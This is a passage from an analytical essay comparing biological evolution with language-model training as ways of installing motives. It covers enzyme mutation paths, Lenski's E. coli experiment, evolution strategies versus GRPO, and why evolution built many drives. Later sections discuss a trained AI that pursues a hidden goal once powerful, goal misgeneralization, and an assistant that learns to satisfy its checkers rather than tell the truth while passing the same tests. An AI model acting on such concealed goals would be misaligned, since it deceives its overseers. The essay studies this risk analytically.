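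*N* here is the effective population size, which accounts for unequal breeding and past population crashes and is usually far below the headcount. Geneticists commonly estimate that it was about 10,000 for humans over much of their past. Bacteria have vastly larger populations, so selection can refine a bacterial enzyme further than it can refine any trait unique to humans.

### An enzyme with 120 possible histories

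Researchers can sometimes build and test every intermediate between two designs. Some bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics by making an enzyme, beta-lactamase, that breaks these drugs apart. Five mutations in the gene for this enzyme together make bacteria tens of thousands of times more resistant to one of the drugs, cefotaxime. The five mutations could occur in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

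Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, made all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put each into the gut bacterium *E. coli* and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop the bacteria growing. They counted an order of mutations as open to selection only if every step raised resistance. Of the 120 possible orders, 18 met this standard.

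This happened mostly because single mutations had more than one effect on the enzyme. One mutation makes the enzyme much better at attacking the drug but also less stable and more likely to clump. On its own, it still raises the amount of drug the bacteria can withstand from 0.088 to 1.4 micrograms per millilitre. Another makes the enzyme more stable but slightly slower. An enzyme that is already stable gains nothing from this, and bacteria with only the second mutation did no better than the original strain. In bacteria that already had the first mutation, adding the second raised the amount they could withstand more than twentyfold, from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre.

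The 18 open orders were far from equally likely. If bigger improvements have a better chance of spreading, as the 2*s* formula implies, two of these orders would account for half of all evolutionary histories. For a second enzyme, at most 29 percent of the orders were open by the same method.

But these bacteria could always reach the best enzyme. From each of the other 31 combinations of mutations, at least one further mutation raised resistance, so the bacteria could not get stuck with a worse enzyme. The experiment is good evidence that selection restricts the order of changes, but it doesn't show that selection missed a better design.

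It also covered only direct routes, in which each mutation occurs once and stays. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* looked at four positions in a different protein and allowed any of the twenty amino acids at each, which makes 160,000 combinations. About a fifth of those measured were lethal, but a protein can often get past a blocked step by taking on another amino acid and losing it later. Proteins therefore have more routes available than the 120 direct ones, although in this study too a few of the open routes accounted for most of the probability.

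### Bacteria that needed 31,000 generations

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and they have been evolving in flasks ever since. Their broth contains a small amount of glucose, which they feed on, and about twelve times as much citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so for years none of the twelve populations could use it.

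After about 31,000 generations, one population of *E. coli* began to use citrate. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested two explanations for why this had taken so long. The ability might have required a single, extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have required other mutations first. The laboratory had kept frozen samples, so the researchers could restart evolution from different points in the population's past. If the first explanation was right, old and recent samples should be equally likely to evolve the ability.

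In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), Blount reports finding no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion of the original strain or 9 trillion more from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, though still very rarely.

The crucial mutation duplicated a gene that *E. coli* already had, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. The original gene is inactive when oxygen is present, but the second copy landed by chance beside a genetic switch that is on in those conditions. The new ability was weak until further mutations improved it, and by about 33,000 generations the population had grown several-fold. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) note in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* that strains with only the duplication and one later mutation can use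 the citrate fully. The bacteria therefore took about fifteen years to reach a huge food supply that was two mutations away from the start.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the first citrate mutation into strains from different stages of the experiment and let each compete against an otherwise identical strain without it. In the original strain, the mutation gave an advantage of about 1 percent, close to the smallest their method could detect. Other mutations arising at that stage made much better use of glucose, and cells with those mutations outcompeted any cell with only a 1 percent advantage. The formula for the chance of spreading assumes no such competition, so it would have overestimated the citrate mutation's prospects. In 11 of 23 later strains, the improvements in using glucose had made the citrate mutation harmful, and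 in five of these it reduced fitness by more than 20 percent. A weak citrate user had time to become a strong one only after further mutations had removed the harm and big glucose improvements had become rarer.

Critics think the experiment exaggerates the role of history. According to *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, *E. coli* that have only citrate to live on can evolve the ability to use it within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of mutation. This is a fair objection to treating citrate use as a miracle of accumulated luck, but it fits Leon and colleagues' explanation well. A weak ability to use citrate helps a great deal immediately when citrate is the only food, but hardly at all when there is glucose to compete over, and selection does not favor an ability for what it could become. The experiment's other eleven populations still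 had not evolved citrate use after 70,000 generations, as Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) report in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

### Old layouts in modern bodies

Animal anatomy still reflects much older evolutionary steps. One example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, it runs from the brain down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and returns to the throat. In a giraffe this route is more than four metres long, though the voice box is not far from the brain. In fish the corresponding nerve takes a short route to a gill, passing behind an artery. As land animals' necks grew longer and their hearts lay further from their heads, the artery pulled the nerve along. Each extra centimetre of nerve did little harm, and no small change could move the nerve to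 the other side of the artery.

A direct nerve to the voice box would work, and fewer than one person in a hundred has one on the right side. In these people, the artery that the nerve normally loops under develops in an unusual place. But the misplaced artery usually runs behind the gullet and sometimes makes swallowing difficult.

Squid swim by filling a cavity with water and squirting it out. The push is proportional to the mass of water times its speed, but the energy used is proportional to the mass times the speed squared. To get the same push from a tenth of the water, a squid has to expel it ten times as fast and use ten times the energy. Fish push a lot of water slowly, which takes much less energy. *Squids and fishes*, an informal comparison, estimates that squid use several times as much energy as fish at moderate speeds.

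Squid and their relatives have nevertheless kept the jet for over 500 million years, according to *Invertebrate Athletes* (O'Dor and Webber, 1991). Selection has greatly improved it. The fast ocean squid *Illex* can sustain about thirty times the swimming power of the nautilus, a slow relative with a more primitive jet. Most of the increase comes from more muscle, more water per squirt, and more of the structures that supply muscles with energy. *Illex* also turns that energy into jet power a little over twice as efficiently. Squid also have fins, but these stop being useful at high speed because squid have no bones. A fish's skeleton works as a set of levers that let waves travel along its body faster than its muscles shorten, so a squid would need a skeleton before it could swim like a tuna.

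Jets also have advantages. They allow rapid acceleration in an escape, and at very low speeds the nautilus uses less energy to travel than a fish does. O'Dor and Webber's early measurements of squid in the wild suggested that they are not very wasteful there, partly because they spend much of their time soaring on currents. A design that looks bad may also suit conditions that the critic has forgotten. In 1997, *squids and fishes* counted the squid's blue, copper-based blood pigment as simply worse than the red pigment of fish. A 2013 update adds that the blue pigment carries oxygen better where oxygen is scarce, as it was in the ancient oceans and still is in deep water.

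The human retina is a disputed case for the same reason. Its nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, so light has to pass through them, and there is a blind spot where they leave the eye. In the squid's retina, the fibres lie behind the light-sensitive cells, so there is no blind spot. Defenders of the human eye reply that Müller cells, support cells that span the retina, guide light to the receptors much as optical fibres would. In fish, the arrangement may also give the receptors room to move in and out of focus as the light changes. These replies show that the layout impairs vision much less than a diagram suggests. An engineer still might not choose it, because it leaves a blind spot and a retina without fibres in the way would not need light guides.

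### How lineages get round some of the limits

Defenders of evolution's abilities have several good replies. The first is that many different gene sequences do the same job. A population can drift from one to another without losing fitness, and come within one mutation of designs that its ancestors could not have reached. Biologists call such a set of connected, equally good sequences a *neutral network*. These networks let populations reach some designs that seem to require a loss of fitness, by a longer route that avoids the loss. They don't help when every route lowers fitness, and drift is slow because selection doesn't push the population towards the useful sequences.

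Gene duplication gets round the problem of one gene having several effects. When a cell has two copies of a gene, one can keep its old function while the other changes. Humans see red and green as different colours because an ancestor's gene for one light-sensitive pigment was duplicated and the two copies then diverged. The second copy still must not be harmful while it changes, and mutations often destroy it before it becomes useful.

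Lineages also reuse old parts. Feathers and the citrate transporter both existed before they took on new functions. Reuse largely answers the objection that half a wing is useless, because the half-wing may have been useful for something else. It also explains why so many layouts are awkward, since a reused part brings along the shape and connections it needed for its original function.

Some lineages are better than others at producing useful inherited variation, a capacity biologists call *evolvability*. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, half of the populations in Lenski's experiment evolved much higher mutation rates and improved slightly faster as a result. But a higher mutation rate also produces more damaged offspring, and several of these populations later evolved lower rates again. The typical population gained about 70 percent in fitness over 50,000 generations,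 whether or not its mutation rate had risen.

Finally, mutations are not spread evenly over the genome, and some kinds of copying error are many times more common than others. Monroe and colleagues reported in 2022 that in thale cress, a small weed, mutations were about half as frequent inside genes as outside them, and less frequent still in essential genes. Critics attributed much of this pattern to errors in identifying mutations. If the pattern is real, fewer mutations damage genes that already work, but needing a particular mutation still doesn't make a plant more likely to get it.

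These replies show that evolution can reach more designs than a simple picture of hill-climbing suggests, but none of the processes they describe lets a lineage take a large loss now for a later gain, or discard a layout that the rest of the body has come to depend on.

### What selection can change in a motive

Nobody has mapped the routes to fear or affection as Weinreich and colleagues mapped the routes to an enzyme. But the strength of a motive seems easy to change. In an experiment in Siberia, breeders bred only the tamest farmed foxes, and within about ten generations many of the young sought out human company.

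Evolution may be unable to rearrange an animal's motives when the intermediate stages are harmful. An animal halfway through replacing fear with a calm calculation of risks would have less fear than its rivals but would not yet calculate well, so it would be less likely to survive. The ability to calculate therefore had to develop in animals that were still afraid. This may be why someone standing on a glass floor above a long drop can know that it is safe and still be unable to step forward. The arrangement may also be useful, because people sometimes misjudge whether a floor is safe, and a fall can kill them. An engineer who copied it without finding out which explanation is right could be copying either a sensible safeguard or a flaw left over from evolution, like the long detour of the giraffe's laryngeal nerve.

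## Whether machine learning escapes those limits

Developers of a language model choose the network's layout, the training data and the rule that scores its output. Training then sets the *parameters*, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Developers therefore control the result less directly than an engineer who decides where every beam of a bridge goes. The argument against copying evolved motivation depends on engineers avoiding the limits of blind search. If training is itself partly blind, they avoid too few of those limits to support the argument.

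### A training step and a generation

Natural selection gets very little information from each animal's life. Whether a rabbit breeds is a yes-or-no result, which carries at most one bit, and it may depend on chance, such as whether the rabbit met a fox. Even a clear result doesn't show which gene made the difference. Gradient descent gets far more information from each step. When a network predicts the wrong word, a procedure called *backpropagation* works back through its layers and calculates, for every parameter, how much a small increase would raise or lower the error. For a network with seven billion parameters, this produces seven billion values and takes about three times as much computation as running the network once.

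Gradient descent can adjust all the parameters together. A human baby has perhaps 70 new mutations among six billion letters of DNA, and none of them arose because it would help. The difference matters most when parts depend on each other. Suppose a network has only two parameters, *a* and *b*, and performs better the larger *a* × *b* is. If both are zero, raising one alone does nothing, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent is as stuck as a lineage that needs two mutations at once. But engineers start networks from small random numbers. If *a* and *b* are both 0.01, each has a slope of 0.01. Gradient descent acts on even that small a slope, whereas chance would outweigh such a slight advantage in a small population of animals. As each parameter grows, the other's slope grows too.

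The direction in which parameters move matters more than how many of them change. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a language model before and after gradient-based reinforcement learning and found that about 95 percent of its parameters had moved by less than a millionth.

Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection, since it follows the slope at the network's current position and can't detect a better solution that lies beyond worse ones. But a network, unlike a lineage, doesn't have to survive each step, so it can start by producing gibberish, and it can get worse for a thousand steps and still recover.

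Reinforcement learning brings back some of the need for working intermediates. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer scores the same, the model learns nothing from that question. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries and answers each question 30 times, it will get at least one right answer on only 3 percent of questions. If only right answers score, it learns nothing from the other 97 percent.

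Engineers can also return to an earlier saved copy of a network when training goes wrong, add layers, or discard the whole design and start again. Lenski's team could restart evolution from frozen samples, but the bacteria could not do this themselves. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, though, so developers usually adapt an existing one and inherit whatever dispositions it has picked up.

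The target of training is usually steadier than an organism's circumstances. Next-word prediction, for example, stays the same task throughout. For bacteria, by contrast, making a poison helps while the neighbours lack the antidote but only wastes energy once they all have it. The target is less steady in reinforcement learning, because developers revise their scoring rules, and a program that learns a game by playing copies of itself faces opponents that keep improving.

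### When random mutation matches gradient descent

Random mutation can nevertheless follow the same path as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple procedure:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.
2. Measure the change in the network's error, Δ*U*.
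3. If the error has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen, keep the mutation with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat.

The number *β* sets how strict the procedure is. When *β* is 0, it keeps every mutation, and when *β* is infinite, it rejects every mutation that increases the error.

Over a short enough distance, any smooth error surface looks like a tilted plane. Half of all random steps go down the tilt and half go up. Rejecting some of the upward steps makes the average movement downhill, while the sideways movements cancel out over many runs. For small mutations and finite *β*, the average path is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. (The learning rate is the number that multiplies the slope to give the step size.) A single run follows the same path with random noise added. In the strictest version, the average movement is still straight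 downhill, but its speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with 90 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 mutated runs closely followed gradient descent. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs produced essentially the same final network as gradient descent.

The proof requires small mutations, an error that depends only on the parameters, and a rule that accepts or rejects each mutation by its effect on the error. With larger mutations, the procedure can still learn but takes a different course, and with very large ones it learns nothing in a reasonable time. The match also fails for more elaborate schemes in which networks exchange information or mutations rearrange the connections. Living populations don't meet several of these conditions, since sex mixes genes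 between individuals and one changed letter of DNA can disable a protein, so the result is much better evidence about algorithms than about biological evolution.

Random mutation is also much slower than gradient descent, even when both follow the same path. In the strict version, each attempted mutation lowers the error on average by *σ*/√(2π) times the steepness of the slope. A mutation of *d* parameters has a typical length of *σ*√*d*, and a gradient step of that length would lower the error by *σ*√*d* times the steepness. The gradient step is therefore √(2π*d*) times as effective, or about 217 times for the network with 7,489 parameters and about 210,000 times for one with seven billion. On these figures, training a large language model by random mutation looks hopeless.

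### Training language models by random perturbation

It turns out to work surprisingly well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a method called *evolution strategies* on seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. All seven had already gone through ordinary training. In each round, the method makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to all the parameters of each copy. Every copy then tackles the same problems and gets a score. The new model is the old one plus an average of the 30 sets of noise, weighted by how far each copy scored above or below the mean:

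new parameters = old parameters + *α* × average of (standardised score × noise)

Here *α* sets the step size. Copies that did badly have negative weights, so the update subtracts their noise. Nature has no equivalent, since the surviving rabbits don't acquire the opposite mutation when a rabbit dies of a harmful one.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Averaged over the seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by 21.4. The smallest model originally solved 0.1 percent of the puzzles. GRPO raised that to 0.5 percent at best, while evolution strategies raised it to 14.4 percent. When a model almost never succeeds, GRPO has hardly any successes to reinforce, but adding noise to the model's parameters can produce a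 slightly different model that succeeds more often.

Abdi and colleagues used the same implementation of evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO, and extended the comparison to three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons. The two teams had two models in common on Countdown, where they found these accuracies (for Qiu and colleagues, the GRPO figure is the better of two settings):

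| Model | Team | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the teams report nearly the same results for evolution strategies but vastly different results for GRPO. Most of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported for evolution strategies on these two models therefore probably comes from a weak reinforcement learning run, even though they tuned the settings for each model. Their finding that 30 random copies are enough to improve a model with billions of parameters has held up.

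In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, using matched computation, on four models, three trained on school mathematics and one on harder problems. On average, GRPO did better when a model had one attempt at each question, and evolution strategies did better when it had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one to be right. For the three models trained on school mathematics, GRPO left the model worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, apparently because it made the approaches the model already used most even more likely, at the expense of rarer ones that sometimes worked. With evolution strategies, the largest model's average on single attempts fell slightly, from 60.1 to 59.6 percent.

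The figure of 210,000 was calculated for steps of equal length, but a random step can be much longer if most of its movement makes no difference. That seems to be the case in these models. Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. When they reset most of the smaller changes to their original values, performance on the trained task barely fell. According to their summary, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) explains the extra distance as a random walk along directions that barely affect the score. Larger models even needed fewer copies. Cutting the number of copies from 64 to 16 lowered the score by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters but by only 0.003 for one with three billion.

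All these models began with abilities learned by gradient descent, so the results show that random search can improve a capable network, which is easier than creating one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports training a language model from scratch without gradients, using up to 1,048,576 copies per step. Its error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a model trained with gradients. But the two models had different architectures, and both were poor compared with modern language models, whose error is about one bit per byte or less.

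Sarkar and colleagues also proved that if the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of parameters grows, the update from evolution strategies converges on the gradient. So random search can succeed by estimating the same gradient that backpropagation calculates, and the claim that random search is too weak to build minds is too broad. Natural selection also needs a generation for each trial, requires every ancestor to survive long enough to reproduce, and has no way to use information from failed mutations. These handicaps probably explain more of its slowness than randomness does.

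### The dispute over human evolution

Some writers use human evolution to predict how training will shape an AI's goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that selecting minds for one outcome produces minds that want something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. By analogy, developers who train an AI to be helpful could get one that has a different goal and pursues it once it has the power to.

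One reply is that evolution never had a single target. Soot in English cities made dark moths harder for birds to see, so selection favoured dark moths until the air became cleaner, and then favoured pale ones. If a breeder chose pale moths for their looks, we would say she was selecting for paleness, not fitness. On this view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

This is a useful warning against treating evolution as a designer with a plan, but it doesn't refute the premise. The breeder's preference for pale moths is what makes them fit, whereas in the wild the colour changes because survival depends on it. The criterion is always reproduction, though what it takes to reproduce keeps changing. Similarly, when a program learns chess against improving opponents, the criterion is always winning, though the moves that win change.

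Critics also question the story about contraception. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, and some foraging societies abandoned newborns they could not feed. Most adults today still have children or want them. People evolved many desires, including for sex, children and things that compete with both, and still have all of them.

This reply is a good argument against the claim that humans abandoned what evolution gave them, but Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. Birth rates in many countries are now too low to maintain the population because old desires have different results in a world with pensions and contraceptive pills. So human history supports the modest claim that a trained motive can stop serving its original purpose when conditions change. Because it is a single case, it gives little idea of how far motives will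 diverge from their purposes, and none of how often this happens.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope objects that evolution shaped minds only indirectly, by selecting genomes that built brains, which then learned from experience. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts a network's parameters after every batch of examples. In this respect, training is more like a childhood than like the evolution of a species, and the developer who writes the reward function plays the role evolution played in shaping the brain's innate rewards.

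Pope is right about the mechanism, and this greatly weakens the analogy. Humans' indifference to fitness is poor evidence about what happens when training acts directly on a mind. Comparing training to how brains learn from reward, rather than to evolution, doesn't remove the problem, though, because people don't simply come to want whatever their brains reward. For example, many would refuse heroin because they know how rewarding it is.

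Experiments on trained networks are better evidence than either comparison. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse still headed for the corner. Pope regards this as consistent behaviour, because the mouse kept doing what training had reinforced. He has a point, but a designer could have predicted the behaviour only if she had noticed that the cheese was always in that corner. The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares's worry without relying on evolution, though the failure was far milder than the catastrophe they predict.

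### Limits on installing a chosen motive

Engineers don't have to rely on blind mutation, keep every intermediate version viable or build on old layouts, but they still can't write a motive into a network as they would write a line of code. They choose the tests, and training finds parameters that pass them.

Different motives can pass the same tests. One version of an assistant might aim to tell the truth, and another to satisfy whoever checks its answers. As long as the checkers know the right answers, both versions give the same answers and get the same scores. Gradient descent then has no slope to follow from one to the other, however many parameters it can adjust. Which version the developers get depends on where the network started and which motive was easier to reach from there, so history matters, as it does when a population drifts among equally fit genes. Unlike nature, developers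 can invent situations where the two motives lead to different answers, but they can only test the situations they think of.

Reinforcement learning, too, can only reinforce a behaviour after it occurs. If a model never admits a mistake, rewarding admissions has no effect. Developers can get round this by showing it written examples, which is an advantage over selection, but the model may learn to imitate the admissions without acquiring the motive the developers intended.

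Changing one disposition can disturb others because the same parameters serve many purposes, as many genes do. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with evolution strategies and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. Ba and colleagues mostly found no such loss with evolution strategies, and they attribute the earlier result to too small a training set. Their evidence is broader, covering four models and several tests, but they too warn that repeated training could still damage some abilities.

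Training might also produce a motive that nobody chose. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, suggest looking for traits that evolved many times independently. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, although their ancestors looked very different, because water resists both in the same way. When separate lineages reach the same solution, the cause probably lies in the problem, so another kind of search may well reach it too. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar add that every such case has preconditions, and that animals without backbones didn't evolve the same shape in the same seas. A trait that is widespread only because of shared ancestry, such as hooves, doesn't count as convergence. By this test, a motive found only in humans is weak evidence about what training will produce. If a motive had evolved separately in, say, octopuses and crows,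 that would be a reason to look for it in a trained network, even if the designers had decided to leave it out.

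## Why evolution built many drives and not one goal

Selection shaped every human drive by its effect on fitness, but fitness is not something people want. Before the twentieth century, nobody had the concept of *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the gene copies an animal passes on through its relatives as well as its own young. People want food and sex for their own sake, not as means to fitness, even though that one standard shaped all their drives. Whether a designer should copy these drives depends partly on why selection didn't produce a single goal of fitness instead.

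### Executing adaptations

A greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck and rolls it back with her bill. If someone removes the egg partway through, she often finishes the movement anyway. The movement evolved because it saved eggs, but once started, it no longer depends on an egg being there.

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An animal follows the routines and pursues the rewards that worked for its ancestors, without checking whether they still work. People are far more flexible than other animals, but the claim fits their motives too. A man who wanted to maximise his fitness would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, since he could father dozens of children without having to support them. Few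 men show much interest in donating, and clinics often have to pay donors.

Some biologists and anthropologists model people as if they maximised fitness, and their predictions are often good. The dung fly model worked the same way. The two views predict much the same behaviour in conditions like those of the past, because the adaptations still raise fitness there. Their predictions differ in new conditions, such as the availability of sperm banks, where Tooby and Cosmides's view predicts behaviour better.

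### Why fitness itself did not become the goal

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about fitness. They eat because food helps them reproduce, give up sweets when sweets become harmful, and never invent condoms. He thinks such creatures are possible in principle. They would not need a separate drive to eat, because a creature that wants descendants, and knows that starving prevents them, will eat. It will also explore without a drive like curiosity if it knows that exploring tends to help it reproduce. Why, then, did selection for fitness alone produce what he calls "a thousand shards of desire"?

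Animals evolved many drives partly because births come so long after the behavior that led to them that they are hard to learn from. An apple eaten in autumn may become fat that keeps an animal alive through the winter, so that it mates in spring and has young in summer. An animal that learned only from births would have to work out from a handful of them which of its thousands of meals had mattered, whereas a sweet taste comes within a second of the bite. This explanation works well for animals that learn purely by trial and error. It is weaker for animals that can predict, because they can act for outcomes they will never observe, as people do when they write wills.

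Evolutionary history also explains part of why humans have many drives. Animals had been learning from rewards for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, it was much simpler for the new reasoning to serve the existing rewards than for evolution to rebuild the system around fitness. We would then expect people to use their intelligence mostly to get what they already wanted, and they do, as cooking and contraception show. Still, selection could have added a desire for descendants and gradually strengthened it until it outweighed everything else. It did add a desire for children, but the other desires remained strong.

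The best explanation for why evolution built many drives is that a single goal is of little use without the knowledge to pursue it. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an agent would do best to want only descendants if it fully understood the causes of reproductive success, but that without this understanding it does better if it also likes food and sex. Selection can easily make a sex drive a little stronger, but it is much harder for selection to build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 percent chance of leading to a birth, and that the chance varies with age and health.

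Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, distinguish information that holds for many generations from information that changes by the day. Fatty food has been worth having for a very long time, so selection can shape a liking for it. Only the hunter can see where the deer are this morning. If people were born knowing everything that selection had responded to, wanting offspring alone would be enough. At the other extreme, genes could fix a response to every possible situation, but the list of instructions would be immense. Rayo and Robson's solution lies between these:

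utility = offspring + a bonus that depends on the action

The bonus reflects the long-lasting information, and the individual chooses an action based on local conditions. Under Rayo and Robson's assumptions about how actions affect fitness, this leads to the same choice as having all the information. For example, people seem to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, and they benefit without knowing any immunology. But the bonus also leads people to sometimes accept fewer offspring in exchange for something else they like. Rayo and Robson see a sign of this in how birth rates fell as incomes rose.

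### Whether the genome is too small

Another explanation is that genes can't specify much about a brain. Pope relied on this limit when he compared training with evolution, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls it the *genomic bottleneck* in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, and a full list of the brain's connections would need roughly 600,000 times the space in the human genome. The genome of a roundworm with 302 neurons has room to list every connection, but ours can only contain rules for growing them.

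Such rules can still pass on a great deal. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador used a small neural network as the "genome" of a larger one. Given the labels of two neurons in the larger network, the small one outputs the strength of their connection. They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and before any training of its own, the larger network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one. On complex problems, the compressed rules also helped it learn new tasks.

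Lack of space in the genome is a poor explanation for why evolution didn't give people the single goal of leaving descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages. Five thousand pages of plain text take up about 15 megabytes, or 2 percent of the genome's capacity. But brains can't read DNA as text. A taste receptor is present at birth, and genes can connect it to the brain's reward system. The idea of a descendant, by contrast, forms through learning, in connections that differ from one brain to another. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the genome can't easily attach a reward to an idea like that. The difficulty can't be absolute, since people everywhere come to care about abstract things such as their reputation, but it helps explain why so many drives start from something the body can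 sense.

### A liking for berries, in numbers

One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples shows how a liking can make up for missing knowledge. Suppose a forager has found berries in a dangerous place. If he goes for them, his chance of surviving the season is *p*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 each time, and which he can judge perfectly. If he goes without, his chance is always 1/3, but he doesn't know this, and his guess, *g*, is a random number between 0 and 1.

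If he cares only about survival, he eats whenever *p* is greater than *g*, and he survives 50 percent of the time. If he also likes berries, and that liking is worth *y* on a scale where survival is worth 1, he eats whenever *p* + *y* is greater than *g*.

We can find the best *y* by looking at the cases where the forager is undecided. With no liking, he is undecided when *p* equals *g*. In those cases *p* averages 1/2, which is better than his 1/3 chance without the berries, so he ought to eat. With a liking of 1/3, he is undecided when *g* is 1/3 more than *p*. Since *g* can't exceed 1, *p* then lies between 0 and 2/3 and averages 1/3, the same as his chance without the berries. Any stronger liking would make him take bad risks. With *y* at 1/3, he survives 52.5 percent of the time. A forager who knew his true chance without the berries would need no liking for them and would survive 55.6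 percent of the time.

The general condition is that the best *y* satisfies

E[Δ | *δ* = −*y*] = 0

where Δ is the true advantage of eating and *δ* is the agent's estimate of it. The strength of a liking therefore depends on the mistakes the agent makes when it is close to undecided. It doesn't measure how valuable the food is on average.

The best *y* also depends on how informative the agent's beliefs are. If the true advantage of some action averages 0.1 + *b* × *δ*, the best *y* is 0.1/*b*. When *b* is 0.5, it is 0.2, and a strong enough belief can override the urge. When *b* is only 0.05, it is 2, which is twice the value of survival, and no belief can override the urge. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why nobody can decide to stop blinking for long, or hold back a cough when choking on a drink.

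They explain temptation similarly. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt but poor information about the chance of famine next year. If he loved steak, he would go on hunts that he rightly judged too dangerous. If he liked it less, he would too often leave a steak in front of him uneaten. It works better if he likes steak moderately but feels worse when he can see one and doesn't eat it. This may be why people put cashews back in the cupboard before dinner. An agent that could track how reliable each kind of information was would not need to feel this conflict.

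### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into a general method for learning agents. It uses two scores. An outer measure, *F*, scores a whole life, as fitness does. An inner reward, *r*, guides what the agent learns during that life. The best inner reward is

*r*\* = arg max over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *R* is the set of rewards the agent could have, and *h* is the history of one life. To estimate the average for one candidate reward, a researcher takes these steps:

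1. Draw an environment at random from those the agent might face.
2. Put a newborn agent in it and let it learn to get as much *r* as it can.
3. Score its whole life with *F*.
4. Repeat in many environments and take the average.

She then keeps the candidate with the highest average. In the berry example, *F* is survival, the candidates are likings of different strengths, and she would keep the one with strength 1/3.

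Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the set *R* includes the reward equal to *F*. The best inner reward in *R* therefore can't do worse than *F*, and their experiments test when it does better.

In the 2009 experiments, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its outer measure rose by one for every step it was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. But it could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst. The best subtracted 0.05 per step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and 0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, the agent avoided thirst so carefully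 that it ate too little.

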